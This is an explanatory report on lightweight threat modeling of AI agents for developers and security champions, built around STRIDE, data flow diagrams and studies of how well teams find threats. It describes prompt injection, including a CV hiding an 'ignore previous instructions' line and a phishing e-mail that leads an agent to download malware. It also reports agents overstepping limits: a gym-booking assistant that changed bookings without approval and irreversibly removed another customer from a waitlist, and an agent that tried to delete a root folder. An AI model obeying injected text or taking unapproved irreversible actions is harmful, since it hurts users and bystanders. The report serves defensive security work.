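# Threat modeling for AI agents by developers and security champions: what lightweight methods can and cannot achieve

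## What threat modeling is, and what changes when the system is an AI agent

Threat modeling is a structured way to work out how an attacker could abuse a system or how it could fail, and what to do about these problems, preferably before anyone builds the system. In practice, a team usually sketches the software, often before any code exists, discusses what could go wrong, and changes the design while changes are still easy. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics".

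Most current practice follows four questions, which Adam Shostack, a security consultant who used to run threat modeling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the plain wording is deliberate. "Working on" directs a team to whatever is changing now, whereas "What are we building?" would invite it to analyse the whole product, including parts finished long ago that it can no longer change easily. The second question avoids the word "threat" so that people without security training can answer it without first arguing about terminology. The third allows a team to reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects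 pictures of identity documents. If the company never uses the pictures again, the sensible answer may be to stop collecting them.

The fourth question began as a nearly mechanical check of whether there was a diagram, whether the team had found some threats and whether it had filed tickets. It later widened to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. In the Manifesto's version, the standard is a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners, but objects that it draws attention away from the long term, because it is hard to say what counts as good enough.

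### Diagrams, boundaries and STRIDE

Any sketch can answer the first question, but the usual choice is a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that moves between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses a circle for a running program, two parallel lines for stored data, a rectangle for a person or system outside the team's control, and an arrow for moving data. For a web shop, the customer's browser would be a rectangle, the ordering program a circle and the customer database a pair of lines.

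The drawing can expose gaps before anyone thinks about attackers. Hernan and colleagues diagram a system that collects sales figures from a sales force, and their first version shows a database that nobody reads. The real database would not exist if nobody read it, so the diagram has left out a user who matters for security.

Microsoft added a dotted line to these symbols to mark a trust boundary, a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. In the web shop, it runs between the browser and the server, because the shop has no control over what a browser sends. Hernan and colleagues describe boundaries as perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, since people trust each other for some purposes and not for others, as when someone trusts a dentist with their teeth but not with their car.

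For the second question, the best-known prompt is STRIDE, a list of six types of threat, each corresponding to a property that a secure system should have. STRIDE comes from *The threats to our products*, a memo to Microsoft's product teams by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999). The memo also distinguishes three terms that people tend to confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen to the system, a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the weakness. Most of the examples below adapt ones in the memo; the full database comes from Hernan and colleagues.

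| Threat | Property at stake | Example in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows who is who | A web page imitates a logon screen, and a user types a password into it |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | Someone on the network alters data in transit, and the receiving program does not notice |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: people cannot credibly deny what they did | A user deletes sensitive files on a system that keeps no log, then denies it |
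| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | A server returns a record without checking whether the requester may see it |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | An attacker fills up a database until it accepts no new entries |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization: people can do only what the system permits them | An ordinary user joins the administrators' group because the software does not check who is asking |

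A team can use the six words as a loose aid to brainstorming, or apply them to each element of the diagram in turn, which is called STRIDE per element. Hernan and colleagues assign all six threats to processes, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows and data stores, and only spoofing and repudiation to outside parties. The server side of their first sales diagram has two processes, two stores and three flows, which makes 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 combinations of element and threat. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that typical diagrams there had between 10 and 150 elements. At two to six threats per element, the largest would produce between 300 and 900 combinations.

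Hernan and colleagues acknowledged a gap in this procedure. Even if every component is safe from a given threat on its own, nobody can yet show that the components stay safe when combined, and threats often appear only then. This limitation matters more for agents than for the sales system.

### How the practice grew heavy and then shrank

Before 1999, threat modeling largely consisted of experienced people thinking hard. The memo turned it into a method that product teams could follow, and from 2004 it was part of Microsoft's formal process for secure development. But the method kept changing, and in a conference talk Shostack (2008) counted more than one new process a year over almost a decade. People added steps to fit their own ideas of what threat modeling should include, without much thought for the extra work. One addition was DREAD, a risk-scoring scheme. In Shostack's view, it supplied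 numbers without defining their scales, which made judgements look like calculations.

According to Shostack + Associates' *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's process had "roughly 17 steps" when Shostack joined in 2006. The first was to list all your assumptions, which is impossible to do completely, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *How could LLMs change threat modeling* adds that nobody ever used the list. The figure of 17 is uncertain. Shostack's 2008 paper, written much closer to the events, mentions nine steps in one published version of the process and as many as eleven in others, though the counts may all be right for different versions. Either way, the process was long for people who had, by Shostack's estimate, at most two hours of recent training in it. Shostack recalls that it worked well with Microsoft's leading experts in the room, but after they left it sometimes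 worked and sometimes "went sideways".

Shostack cut the process to five steps and then to four: draw the system, list the threats, deal with them, and check the result. *Security Briefs*, a 2008 Microsoft magazine column, gives a quick version in which you draw the application on a whiteboard, mark trust boundaries with dotted lines, brainstorm threats, and turn to STRIDE when you get stuck. The older advice to "think like an attacker" was dropped because it meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it. Shostack compares the advice to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

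Agile teams, which deliver software in short cycles, needed an even smaller method. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020) recommends threat modeling "little and often". A first session lasts 90 minutes, covers only the smallest useful part of the system, and gives about a third of its time to each of the first three questions. Product owners attend as well as programmers because they know what a loss would cost the business. A security specialist is welcome but not necessary. The guide contrasts this approach with PASTA and OCTAVE, two more elaborate methods suited to full-time specialists. It also describes teams that tried comprehensive approaches and ran out of time and patience before finding any real threats.

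### How an agent works

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a database search, a mail server or a payment service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies from five countries, divides an agent into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

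The parts work in a loop. In an invented example, a support agent answers customers' e-mails and can issue small refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. An ordinary program combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's e-mail into one long text for the model. The model only produces text, so it cannot reach the database or the payment service itself. To look up the customer's order, it writes a request that names a tool and fills in the details. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The next output may contain a refund request, and the one after that may be a reply to the customer. The loop ends when the model produces no further request.

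The growing text is the agent's short-term memory. Many agents also save notes to a store and read them back in later runs, so something in Monday's e-mail can affect what the agent does on Thursday. People normally design and configure the system, but nobody has to approve each turn of the loop unless the designers require it.

### What makes agents awkward to model

Three properties of this arrangement cause problems for methods developed for ordinary software. The most basic is that instructions and data share one channel. In the loop above, the model receives the company's rules and the customer's complaint as parts of the same text. Older software can keep instructions and data apart. When a program puts a customer's name into a database query, the developer can send the command and the name separately, so that no name can act as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it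 may be worse)*, written by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model has no equivalent. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and other text as data.

Prompt injection exploits this. It is an attack in which text the model reads acts as an instruction the operator did not give. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. Specialists call this form indirect because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. The attack requires only a model that will read untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that an outsider could have written or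 altered.

An attack on a system that only produces scores can cause a bad score, but an attack on an agent can cause harmful actions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing e-mail with hidden instructions that lead an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The sender has no rights on the company's network but uses the agent's. Security practitioners have long called this pattern a confused deputy, in which a component with many privileges misuses them on behalf of someone with few. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", that training and filtering can make the attack harder, and that there may never be a complete fix.

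STRIDE covers the result under elevation of privilege, where Kohnfelder and Garg already listed untrusted data that runs as code. They attributed this to a programming error such as a buffer overrun, but it can happen with a language model without any error, because acting on text is the model's normal function. The diagram helps less, because an arrow labelled "customer e-mail" looks the same whether it ends at a mail archive or at an agent. The standard chart of threats per element also does not list elevation of privilege for data flows. A team therefore has to catch the problem at the circle that stands for the agent, and will do so only if someone present knows that the e-mail can contain instructions.

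The second property is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a team has to reason about a range of behaviour. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. Attackers could also exploit rare failures in ordinary software by setting up the exact conditions that triggered them, but once a developer had reproduced and fixed such a flaw, the same input would normally stay harmless. An agent that refuses a malicious request once may still comply with the same request later. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, only statistical assurances are possible for AI, and even those carry wide uncertainty.

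Finally, the agent's model chooses the sequence of actions at run time. In a conventional program, developers write the order of steps in code, and a reviewer can follow it. A diagram of an agent shows which tools it can reach, but not when or in what order it will use them. With four tools and five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, not counting the different inputs the agent could pass in each call. Tools that look harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Hernan and colleagues admitted this gap in 2006, but an agent can combine its tools differently in every run.

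This can go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case, reported by ABC News the day before, of an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user got the booking, but nobody had asked for those steps, and a designer who thought of the agent as "reads timetable, books class" would not have included them in a diagram.

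Sources disagree about how far all this should change the practice. The Infosecurity Magazine piece argues that AI challenges all four questions and that teams need new frameworks. The six agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents are still software on networks. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* takes a middle position, keeping data flows and trust boundaries but adding prompt construction, memory, tool permissions and human approval points to what a team should map. All three argue from how the technology works, and none provides measurements of what teams find with each approach. Still, agents seem to cause problems mainly for the diagram and STRIDE. The four questions, which Shostack applies even to crossing a busy street, assume nothing about how software behaves.

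### Champions and lightweight methods

For most agents, someone who is not a specialist in AI security will have to ask the questions. Often this is a developer or a security champion, a product team member who looks after the team's security without being a security specialist. In 2008, Shostack gave two reasons for letting engineers do threat modeling without experts: experts are in short supply, and people who analyse their own design come to understand its security and feel responsible for it. The Manifesto goes further and lists reliance on a "hero threat modeler", someone thought to have a special talent for the work, among the habits that hold teams back.

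Champions have other jobs, which limits the methods they can use. Here, a lightweight method is one that people can learn in hours and apply in a meeting, with few documents. The four questions on a whiteboard and STRIDE as a brainstorming prompt both qualify, but the 17-step process does not.

Nobody seems to publish a count of AI security specialists, so the evidence that they are scarce is indirect. General security staff are not especially scarce everywhere. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates a national workforce of about 143,000 and a shortfall of only about 3,800. Shortages of skills and money seem to be bigger problems. ISC2 (2025), a professional association, surveyed 16,029 security professionals worldwide. ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* reports that 33% said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their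 teams adequately, and 29% said they could not afford people with the skills they needed. In a survey of about 1,000 respondents for SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills, and SANS ranks AI as the top gap. SANS sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

Expert opinion supports this. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and judge that the gap between AI adoption and readiness to secure it is still widening. Some of these authors disclose that they also work for companies that sell AI security services. David C observes that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they think it resembles the database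 attacks they already know how to stop. A champion who asks the company's security team for help with an agent may therefore get confident advice based on the wrong comparison.

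## What developers and security champions find, and what they miss

A champion planning a first session on an agent has to decide whom to invite, and afterwards how far to trust a list of threats that a few non-specialists wrote in an afternoon. Interviews with agent developers show what such people worry about, but not how much they overlook, because measuring that would require a complete list of the agent's threats. The best figures on what teams overlook come from experiments on ordinary software, so a champion has to combine those figures with the interviews.

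### What agent developers worry about

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All had built agents for end users and had tried to reduce the risks. Seven worked on customer support, so their products may have resembled the invented agent that answers e-mails and issues refunds.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They described the product, picked the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight (such as accountability, or privacy protection and security), and rated how relevant certain agent risks were to the product. The risks came from the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue. The researchers then drew five risks at random from those the developer had rated as relevant. In the interview, which lasted about an hour, the developer ranked the five and explained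 the order.

Each developer also drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, which for the support agent might be "the agent refunds someone who is owed nothing". Possible causes go on the left, such as a forged receipt, a misread order number or a hidden instruction in a PDF. The developer writes the controls meant to stop each cause between that cause and the risk, such as a check of the order number against the payment record. Consequences go on the right, with the controls that limit them, such as a daily cap on refunds.

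From the interviews, Lee and colleagues identified ten risks. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model inaccuracy | 19 | The agent misreads a complaint and acts on the mistake |
| Unexplainable or untraceable actions | 16 | Nobody can tell why one customer got a refund and another did not |
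| Sharing confidential or personal information | 14 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected resources | 10 | The agent overwrites customer records |
| Policy violation | 8 | The agent grants a refund that its instructions forbid |
| Poor reproducibility | 8 | The same complaint succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | The agent's team and the payments team blame each other for a wrong refund |
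| Compounding errors | 7 | A mistake in reading the PDF spoils the record lookup and then the refund |
| Compounding latency | 4 | Every extra step delays the reply |
| Unauthorized use | 3 | An outsider takes control of the agent and uses its access |

These numbers count the developers who mentioned each theme. They do not measure how common or serious the problem is, and developers who did not mention a risk may still have known about it. Still, the themes mentioned most often mostly concern agents that do their jobs badly or cannot account for what they did. Some of the fears came from experience. One developer's IT agent caught the attention of the company's cybersecurity team when it tried to find and delete the root folder.

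Prompt injection has no row of its own, although two of the developers quoted in the paper raised it. One of them, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection against it at every step. The nearest questionnaire item was labeled "exploit trust mismatch", which the Atlas defines in terms of injection attacks that get past a trust boundary. One developer ranked this item last of five, and the paper describes that developer as postponing the risk of someone exploiting users' trust in the agent, which is a different problem. Either the developer or the researchers seem to have gone by the label instead of the definition. The same confusion could easily arise in a meeting where nobody has written definitions to consult.

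### How developers rank risks and what they do about them

When the developers explained their rankings, they mostly talked about whether the product would succeed. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 how bad a failure in production would be, 11 whether the company would break regulations, and 9 whether the risk mattered to clients or current business priorities. They also considered how ready they were to deal with a risk. Fourteen gave a risk less weight when they trusted the model, tools and other parts of the system. One ranked invented tool calls low because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". Developers also ranked risks lower if they seemed easy to fix, and could rank a risk higher if the fix was poorly understood.

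Ranking threats by their effect on product success makes sense for leaks of customer data, which hurt both the customers and the business. One developer put such leaks first because clients were always asking about them. This ranking works less well for a threat that leaves the product running normally. If a hidden instruction in a PDF makes the support agent copy one customer's details into a reply to a stranger, the agent still answers promptly and no quality score falls.

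Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses and threats to end users' privacy. The privacy example is in some tension with their count of 14 developers who worried about leaks of confidential or personal information. They seem to distinguish data that the company or its clients want to protect from the broader loss of privacy that comes from giving agents access to people's lives. A team will probably raise leaks of company or client data without help, but a champion may have to ask about the broader loss of privacy.

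Nine of the 35 described agents as too new for their organisations to have established practices, resources, expertise or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement and on experience with systems that were not agents. One complained of having "zero resources available", and another said that few senior colleagues had built agents and nobody was ready to take responsibility. A smaller company is unlikely to offer its developers more than IBM, which had an AI ethics board and AI governance software at the time, although the researchers did not examine how well these covered agents.

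Fifteen developers said they had limited ownership of risks in parts of the system that other teams had built or that the developers considered outside their own job. One agent depended on another team's tool that had a known vulnerability, but that team did not treat fixing it as a priority. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards added engineering work, and nine had put safeguards off for lack of time.

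Many of the safeguards the developers did choose made the product less of an agent. Fifteen developers restricted how freely it could adapt, for instance with fixed responses or predetermined actions. Eight limited its tools or their use, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier or narrower tasks. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries, and now runs the agent as a predefined workflow. Lee and colleagues see a tension, because customers want the freedom that developers take away. From a security point of view, however, some of that freedom may never have been necessary, since an agent that refunds broken lamps does not need to devise new ways to do so.

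Seventeen developers also worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards were themselves language models, and ten struggled to assess the risks.

All of this evidence comes from one company and from what people said about their own work. Nobody inspected the agents to find out which threats the developers had missed. The sample probably overrepresents careful developers, since the researchers recruited only those who had already dealt with agent risks. Three of the people who coded the interviews worked for IBM, though they discussed the themes with colleagues outside the company.

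Developers' trouble with threat modeling may start at the question "What can go wrong?" In *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI*, a developer's account of a training course, Yun (2026) writes that "What are we working on?" feels familiar to developers, who often discuss components around a whiteboard. "What can go wrong?" can feel less so, and some developers write down two well-known attacks on websites and then get stuck. Yun works for the firm that sells the course, which makes the enthusiasm for training less reliable, but a developer has little reason to make up this difficulty.

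### How much a trained team finds

Researchers need a reference list of the real threats to measure what a team misses. They can then calculate precision, the share of reported threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that the team reported. Suppose the support agent has 20 real threats. A team that reports ten, of which eight are real, has a precision of 8/10 = 0.8 and a recall of 8/20 = 0.4. A team with high precision can fail to notice its low recall, because nearly every threat on its list looks right and the list doesn't show which threats are missing.

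*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, reports these measurements for STRIDE. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science analysed a digital newspaper publishing system. They worked in teams of three to five, with about 50 pages of documentation. Each student had three 2.5-hour lectures and a four-hour lab, and the teams then had about ten days to finish at home.

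The teams applied STRIDE to each element of a data flow diagram, using a published catalogue of detailed threats as a guide, and wrote up every threat as a short scenario. In the first two years, two of the researchers judged the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. The researchers counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue and applied to the system but the team gave no example of it.

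In those years, the system had no security controls. In the third year, the teams added authentication and authorization to the system before analysing it, which made their diagrams much larger.

| Average per team | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Person-hours spent | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |
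| Valid threats per person-hour, excluding write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 valid threats and 5 invalid ones, and missed 39. Teams found 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. They had already saved effort by describing each kind of threat once instead of repeating it for every similar element. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that without this shortcut, one analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

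Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. The team that found 53 also reported the most invalid threats, 15. The number of valid threats a team found was not related to the hours it spent.

Some types of threat were harder than others. For denial of service, the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. For repudiation, they reported about as many invalid threats as valid ones, often with scenarios too vague to judge. The researchers thought long checklists had overwhelmed the teams. They noticed no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting.

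The students had little idea how much they had missed, as conversations at the final exams confirmed. They rated drawing the diagram and matching threat types to it as easy, and finding and documenting threats as normal. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them, with a correlation of 0.81. This is suggestive at best, because there were only ten teams and finding many threats could itself make the work feel hard. Still, when everyone says a session was easy, there is some reason to suspect that they missed threats.

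The third-year results hint that STRIDE helped the students think of requirements they would otherwise have missed. Before the analysis, the four teams had to write requirements for authentication, and all of them assumed that it would exist. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired, and protection for login details in transit. They also realised that customers need a way to tell the real system from a fake. Some improvement would be likely on any second look, and no group took a second look without STRIDE. But the change was large enough to suggest that a structured prompt helps people question what they take for granted.

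A product team cannot apply these percentages directly to its own agent. Developers know their system much better than students who have read 50 pages about someone else's, but few champions will get the students' seven and a half hours of lectures. The answer key also came from a catalogue for ordinary software, so it doesn't cover prompt injection. Recall gives every threat equal weight, whereas a team would gladly miss ten trivial ones to catch a serious one. In an industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a first list is mostly right but omits more than half of the threats that belong on it.

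### Does security expertise help?

Ordinary developers miss a lot, and the evidence that bringing in a security expert helps is weaker than one might expect, though it comes from a game rather than real threat modeling.

In the game, called Decisions and Disruptions, a team protects a small hydroelectric company represented by a Lego model. In each of four rounds, the team has $100,000 to spend on defences such as firewalls, staff training and network monitoring, which it chooses from a menu. A game master then reports which attacks got through. The attacks follow a fixed script, so all teams face the same ones.

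Frey, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ran the game with 43 players in 12 teams. Four teams were made up of people with a security background, four of other computer scientists and four of managers. Each team was scored by how many of 33 attacks it stopped. Security teams had the two lowest scores, 22 and 26. A team of IT engineers without a security background had the highest, 31, and all four teams of managers scored between 27 and 29.

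Two teams of security experts scored low. Four doctoral students in security refused to buy a threat assessment, saying experts did not need one. They spent early money on encryption and advanced monitoring, while simple attacks got through an office with no firewall and untrained staff. Four security consultants did buy the assessment, but said they already knew what was in it and then ignored its warnings about data theft. They kept postponing encryption until the final round, even after a first theft. Security teams expressed more confidence than the others throughout, while the winning engineers expected a disaster until the end.

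One influential person could help or harm a team. In the consultants' team, a senior engineer dismissed the value of the company's data, and the others agreed. Another security team was starting to do the same until a player with decades of experience persuaded it to encrypt its databases, which prevented two serious thefts. In the doctoral students' team, one player argued for basic defences but could not persuade the others.

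Twelve teams are too few to compare the groups statistically, and Frey and colleagues claim no significant difference in scores. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) covers 208 games, which a large national public organisation ran over 16 months. The 948 players included company directors, police officers, risk analysts and security specialists. They played modified versions in which attacks cost money and a team could go bankrupt. No professional background made a significant difference to the results.

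Teams with several kinds of expertise did no better either. Of these teams, 32% went bust, compared with 28% of teams whose members shared a background, and the difference could easily be chance. This casts some doubt on the common advice to invite people from as many departments as possible.

However, the result does not prove that expertise is useless. Among the 35 teams made up entirely of security specialists, 20% went bust, against 30% of all teams. That difference would matter to a company, but 35 teams are too few to distinguish it from luck. Specialist teams that survived lost slightly more money than average, so specialists may have avoided disasters but taken more small losses. The researchers also judged expertise only by job title, which is a poor guide to actual experience.

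Shreeve and colleagues had usable recordings of eight games, all played by teams of security experts. Only one team used any systematic form of threat modeling. Most teams bought firewalls at once without discussing what these would protect, and one player asked, "But you've got to have a Firewall, haven't you?" A developer who answers every concern about an agent with a stricter instruction in its prompt is similarly choosing a familiar solution before describing the problem.

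The game does not test one likely advantage of expertise, the ability to think of threats that nobody has mentioned. This is the hard part of answering "What can go wrong?", but players only choose from a list of defences against attacks that someone else designed. With an agent, a person who understands prompt injection will help more than someone with a more senior title who does not. The game studies support the more limited conclusion that a security background does not protect people from overconfidence or from skipping the analysis.

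### What a few hours of help can change

Several researchers have tested whether a little help changes what people do at work. Weir, Blair and colleagues proposed six hours of facilitated workshops over three months for teams without access to security experts (*Promoting Developer Security*). Weir, Becker and Blair later fitted three workshops into less than one working day and tried them with 88 developers in eight organisations (*Incorporating software security*, 2022). They designed the workshops to work without security specialists or product managers, who decide what developers spend their time on, because many teams could not get either to attend.

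The series begins with a game based on Decisions and Disruptions, in which developers play product managers who have to choose between security improvements. Stopping every attack is almost impossible, so players learn that choosing which ones to address is a business decision. The developers then ask of their own project, "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" For the support agent, answers might include "a customer might claim the same refund twice" or "a stranger might trick the agent into sending him someone's address". A facilitator writes down every suggestion. Participants vote with coloured dots on which threats are most likely and which would do the most damage, select about four, and sketch solutions with rough costs.

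The researchers considered teaching threat modeling first, but decided to try the simplest approach that might work and gave no training in it. Participants needed very little guidance to identify threats. Weir and colleagues judged that the workshops helped teams find security issues, rank them and make the case for them to product managers. The workshops seemed to work best for groups with little security expertise, and when development team leaders ran them.

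That judgement rests on interviews and on 47 hours of recorded workshop discussions and presentations. These can show that a team thought of threats and argued for fixing them, but not what share of the threats it missed. The students' experience with STRIDE is a reason not to assume that a lively discussion found every threat. Weir and colleagues call part of their contribution an existence proof, meaning that workshops like these can help, not that they always will.

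They also cite two less successful attempts. Türpe and colleagues studied a large project after a single security test and workshop for 37 of its members. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. Poller and colleagues followed another attempt to teach developers about the security of their own product, where pressure to add features left no room for security work. Both groups of developers had learned about real problems, but that knowledge was not enough on its own to make the attempts succeed.

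The most concrete results come from *The Battle for New York*, a study by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues of 25 people at New York City's cyber defence organisation, which had not used threat modeling before. Participants learned a method from military planning called Center of Gravity in a 60-minute group class, then spent 60 minutes individually applying it to their own jobs. In this method, a person identifies the one asset their objective depends on, lists what that asset needs to work, asks what could take those things away, and plans a defence.

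Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were using the method regularly without a reminder, and 23 agreed that it was useful in their daily work. Together they had proposed 147 defensive measures, 64% of them new to the organisation. Over the 120 days of log data that the researchers examined, measures designed by participants blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts. They also led to the repair of three previously unknown weaknesses in web servers.

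This is one of the few studies of threat modeling to report attacks that failed, but a product team with a part-time champion should expect less. The participants defended networks for a living, so they had the skills and the authority to act on their own ideas. Their instructor had six months of university training in threat modeling and had watched them work for four days beforehand. The participants had also volunteered, and without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of this would have happened anyway.

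None of these studies evaluates a security champion programme, so the case for champions is indirect. It rests mainly on Weir and colleagues' finding that workshops work well when someone from the development team leads them, and on the New York result that a method can remain in use for at least a month after the instructor leaves.

### Whom to invite, for how long, and when

Four to six people should be enough for the invented support agent. The student teams had three to five members, and those in Frey and colleagues' game had two to six. The developers who build the agent should attend because they know its tools and how it fails. A champion or team lead can run the session, as in the workshops that Weir and colleagues found most effective.

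The other places should go to people who can fill a particular gap, since mixing professions did not in itself improve results in the game. One could go to whoever maintains the refund tool. Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of risks in other teams' components or outside their own role, and having the owner in the room makes it easier to settle who will fix something. Another could go to the product manager, who can approve the engineering work that 22 of the developers named as a burden. If the product manager cannot come, the team can present its few most important threats afterwards, with a cost for each solution, as Weir and colleagues planned for.

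A team need not wait for a security specialist to hold the session, but someone present must understand prompt injection. If nobody does, a colleague should learn the basics beforehand and explain them at the start. Everyone should then write down threats individually before the discussion begins. One group in Weir and colleagues' trials used sticky notes, which give quiet participants a chance to post their ideas before a confident senior colleague can dismiss them.

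Teams can use the student results to decide how long to spend on threat modeling. In a 90-minute session like the one described earlier, drawing the system and looking for threats take about an hour. Four people would spend four person-hours on this and find about seven valid threats, at a rate of 1.8 per person-hour. The student teams each spent roughly 12 person-hours before writing anything up, equivalent to three hours each for four people, and still found only about a third of the threats. A second session is therefore more useful than a polished report on the first. It can start with denial of service and repudiation, where the students did worst. One line per threat is enough at this stage, because full write-ups took half of the students' time.

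The team also has to keep the diagram small. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a small company's system that resembles the support agent, since it uses language models to process customers' e-mails and PDF attachments. Its diagram has 46 elements: 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. That is almost exactly the size that took the third-year students 74 person-hours. The researchers did the analysis themselves and concentrated on four processes that involve language models, along with the data going in and out of them. This leaves about 15 elements, close to the average diagram in the first two years. A champion could make the same cut for a first session and write down what it leaves out.

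The best time to threat model is when the team has a rough design but has not yet promised anyone what the agent will do. The diagram is still small, and the work can take much longer once a system has grown, as the students found in their third year. The team can also remove a tool or add an approval step without taking away something customers already use. It should hold another session whenever the agent gets a new tool or model, because some of the IBM developers found that products and models changed faster than they could evaluate and add safeguards.

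## Describing the agent in words the whole team shares

The facts about an agent that matter for security are often ones nobody in the room has looked up, such as which account it logs in with or whether its mail tool can send email to any address. Developers tend to find "What are we working on?" easy to answer, and a team can spend its half-hour drawing boxes that everyone already agrees on. Writing a one-page description of the agent in plain words is a quick way to uncover the missing facts.

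### Nine questions on one page

Before the meeting, the developer who knows the agent's configuration best answers nine questions in a sentence or two each. The answers should come from the settings and the code, because a developer working from memory tends to describe what the team intended. "We don't know" is an acceptable answer if it includes the name of someone who will find out. At the meeting, someone who did not write the answers reads them aloud and the others correct them. Technical terms go next to the plain questions so that the team can later search security guidance or talk to a specialist without having to translate the questions.

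This paragraph fully describes the invented support agent used as an example throughout the report. It works for an online lamp shop that receives about 300 customer e-mails a day. A converter turns PDF attachments, such as receipts and warranty forms, into text. The agent's four tools let it search customer records, send e-mail, issue refunds of up to 200 euros, and save a note about a customer. No employee approves a reply or refund before it goes out.

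| Plain question | Technical term | Answer for the support agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | Inputs, context | E-mails, PDF attachments, customer records, its own notes, and the results its tools return |
| Who can write what it reads? | Untrusted content | Anyone who knows the support address; customers also type the delivery notes in their own records |
| What can it see? | Data access, read permissions | Names, addresses and orders of every customer, not only the one who wrote; no card numbers |
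| What can it do? | Capabilities | Search records, send e-mail to any address, refund up to 200 euros at a time, save notes |
| Which actions cannot be undone? | Irreversible actions | A sent e-mail; in practice also a refund, once the money has reached the customer's bank |
| Whose credentials does it use? | Identity, privileges | One service account for all customers; its database login also permits changes to records |
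| What does it remember? | Persistent memory | A short note on each customer, which it reads when that customer writes again |
| Which other agents or tools does it trust? | Dependencies, trust relationships | An outside firm's PDF converter, the payments team's refund tool and a bought language model; no other agents |
| Who would notice a failure? | Monitoring, detection | Finance checks total refunds once a month; nobody reads the replies unless a customer complains |

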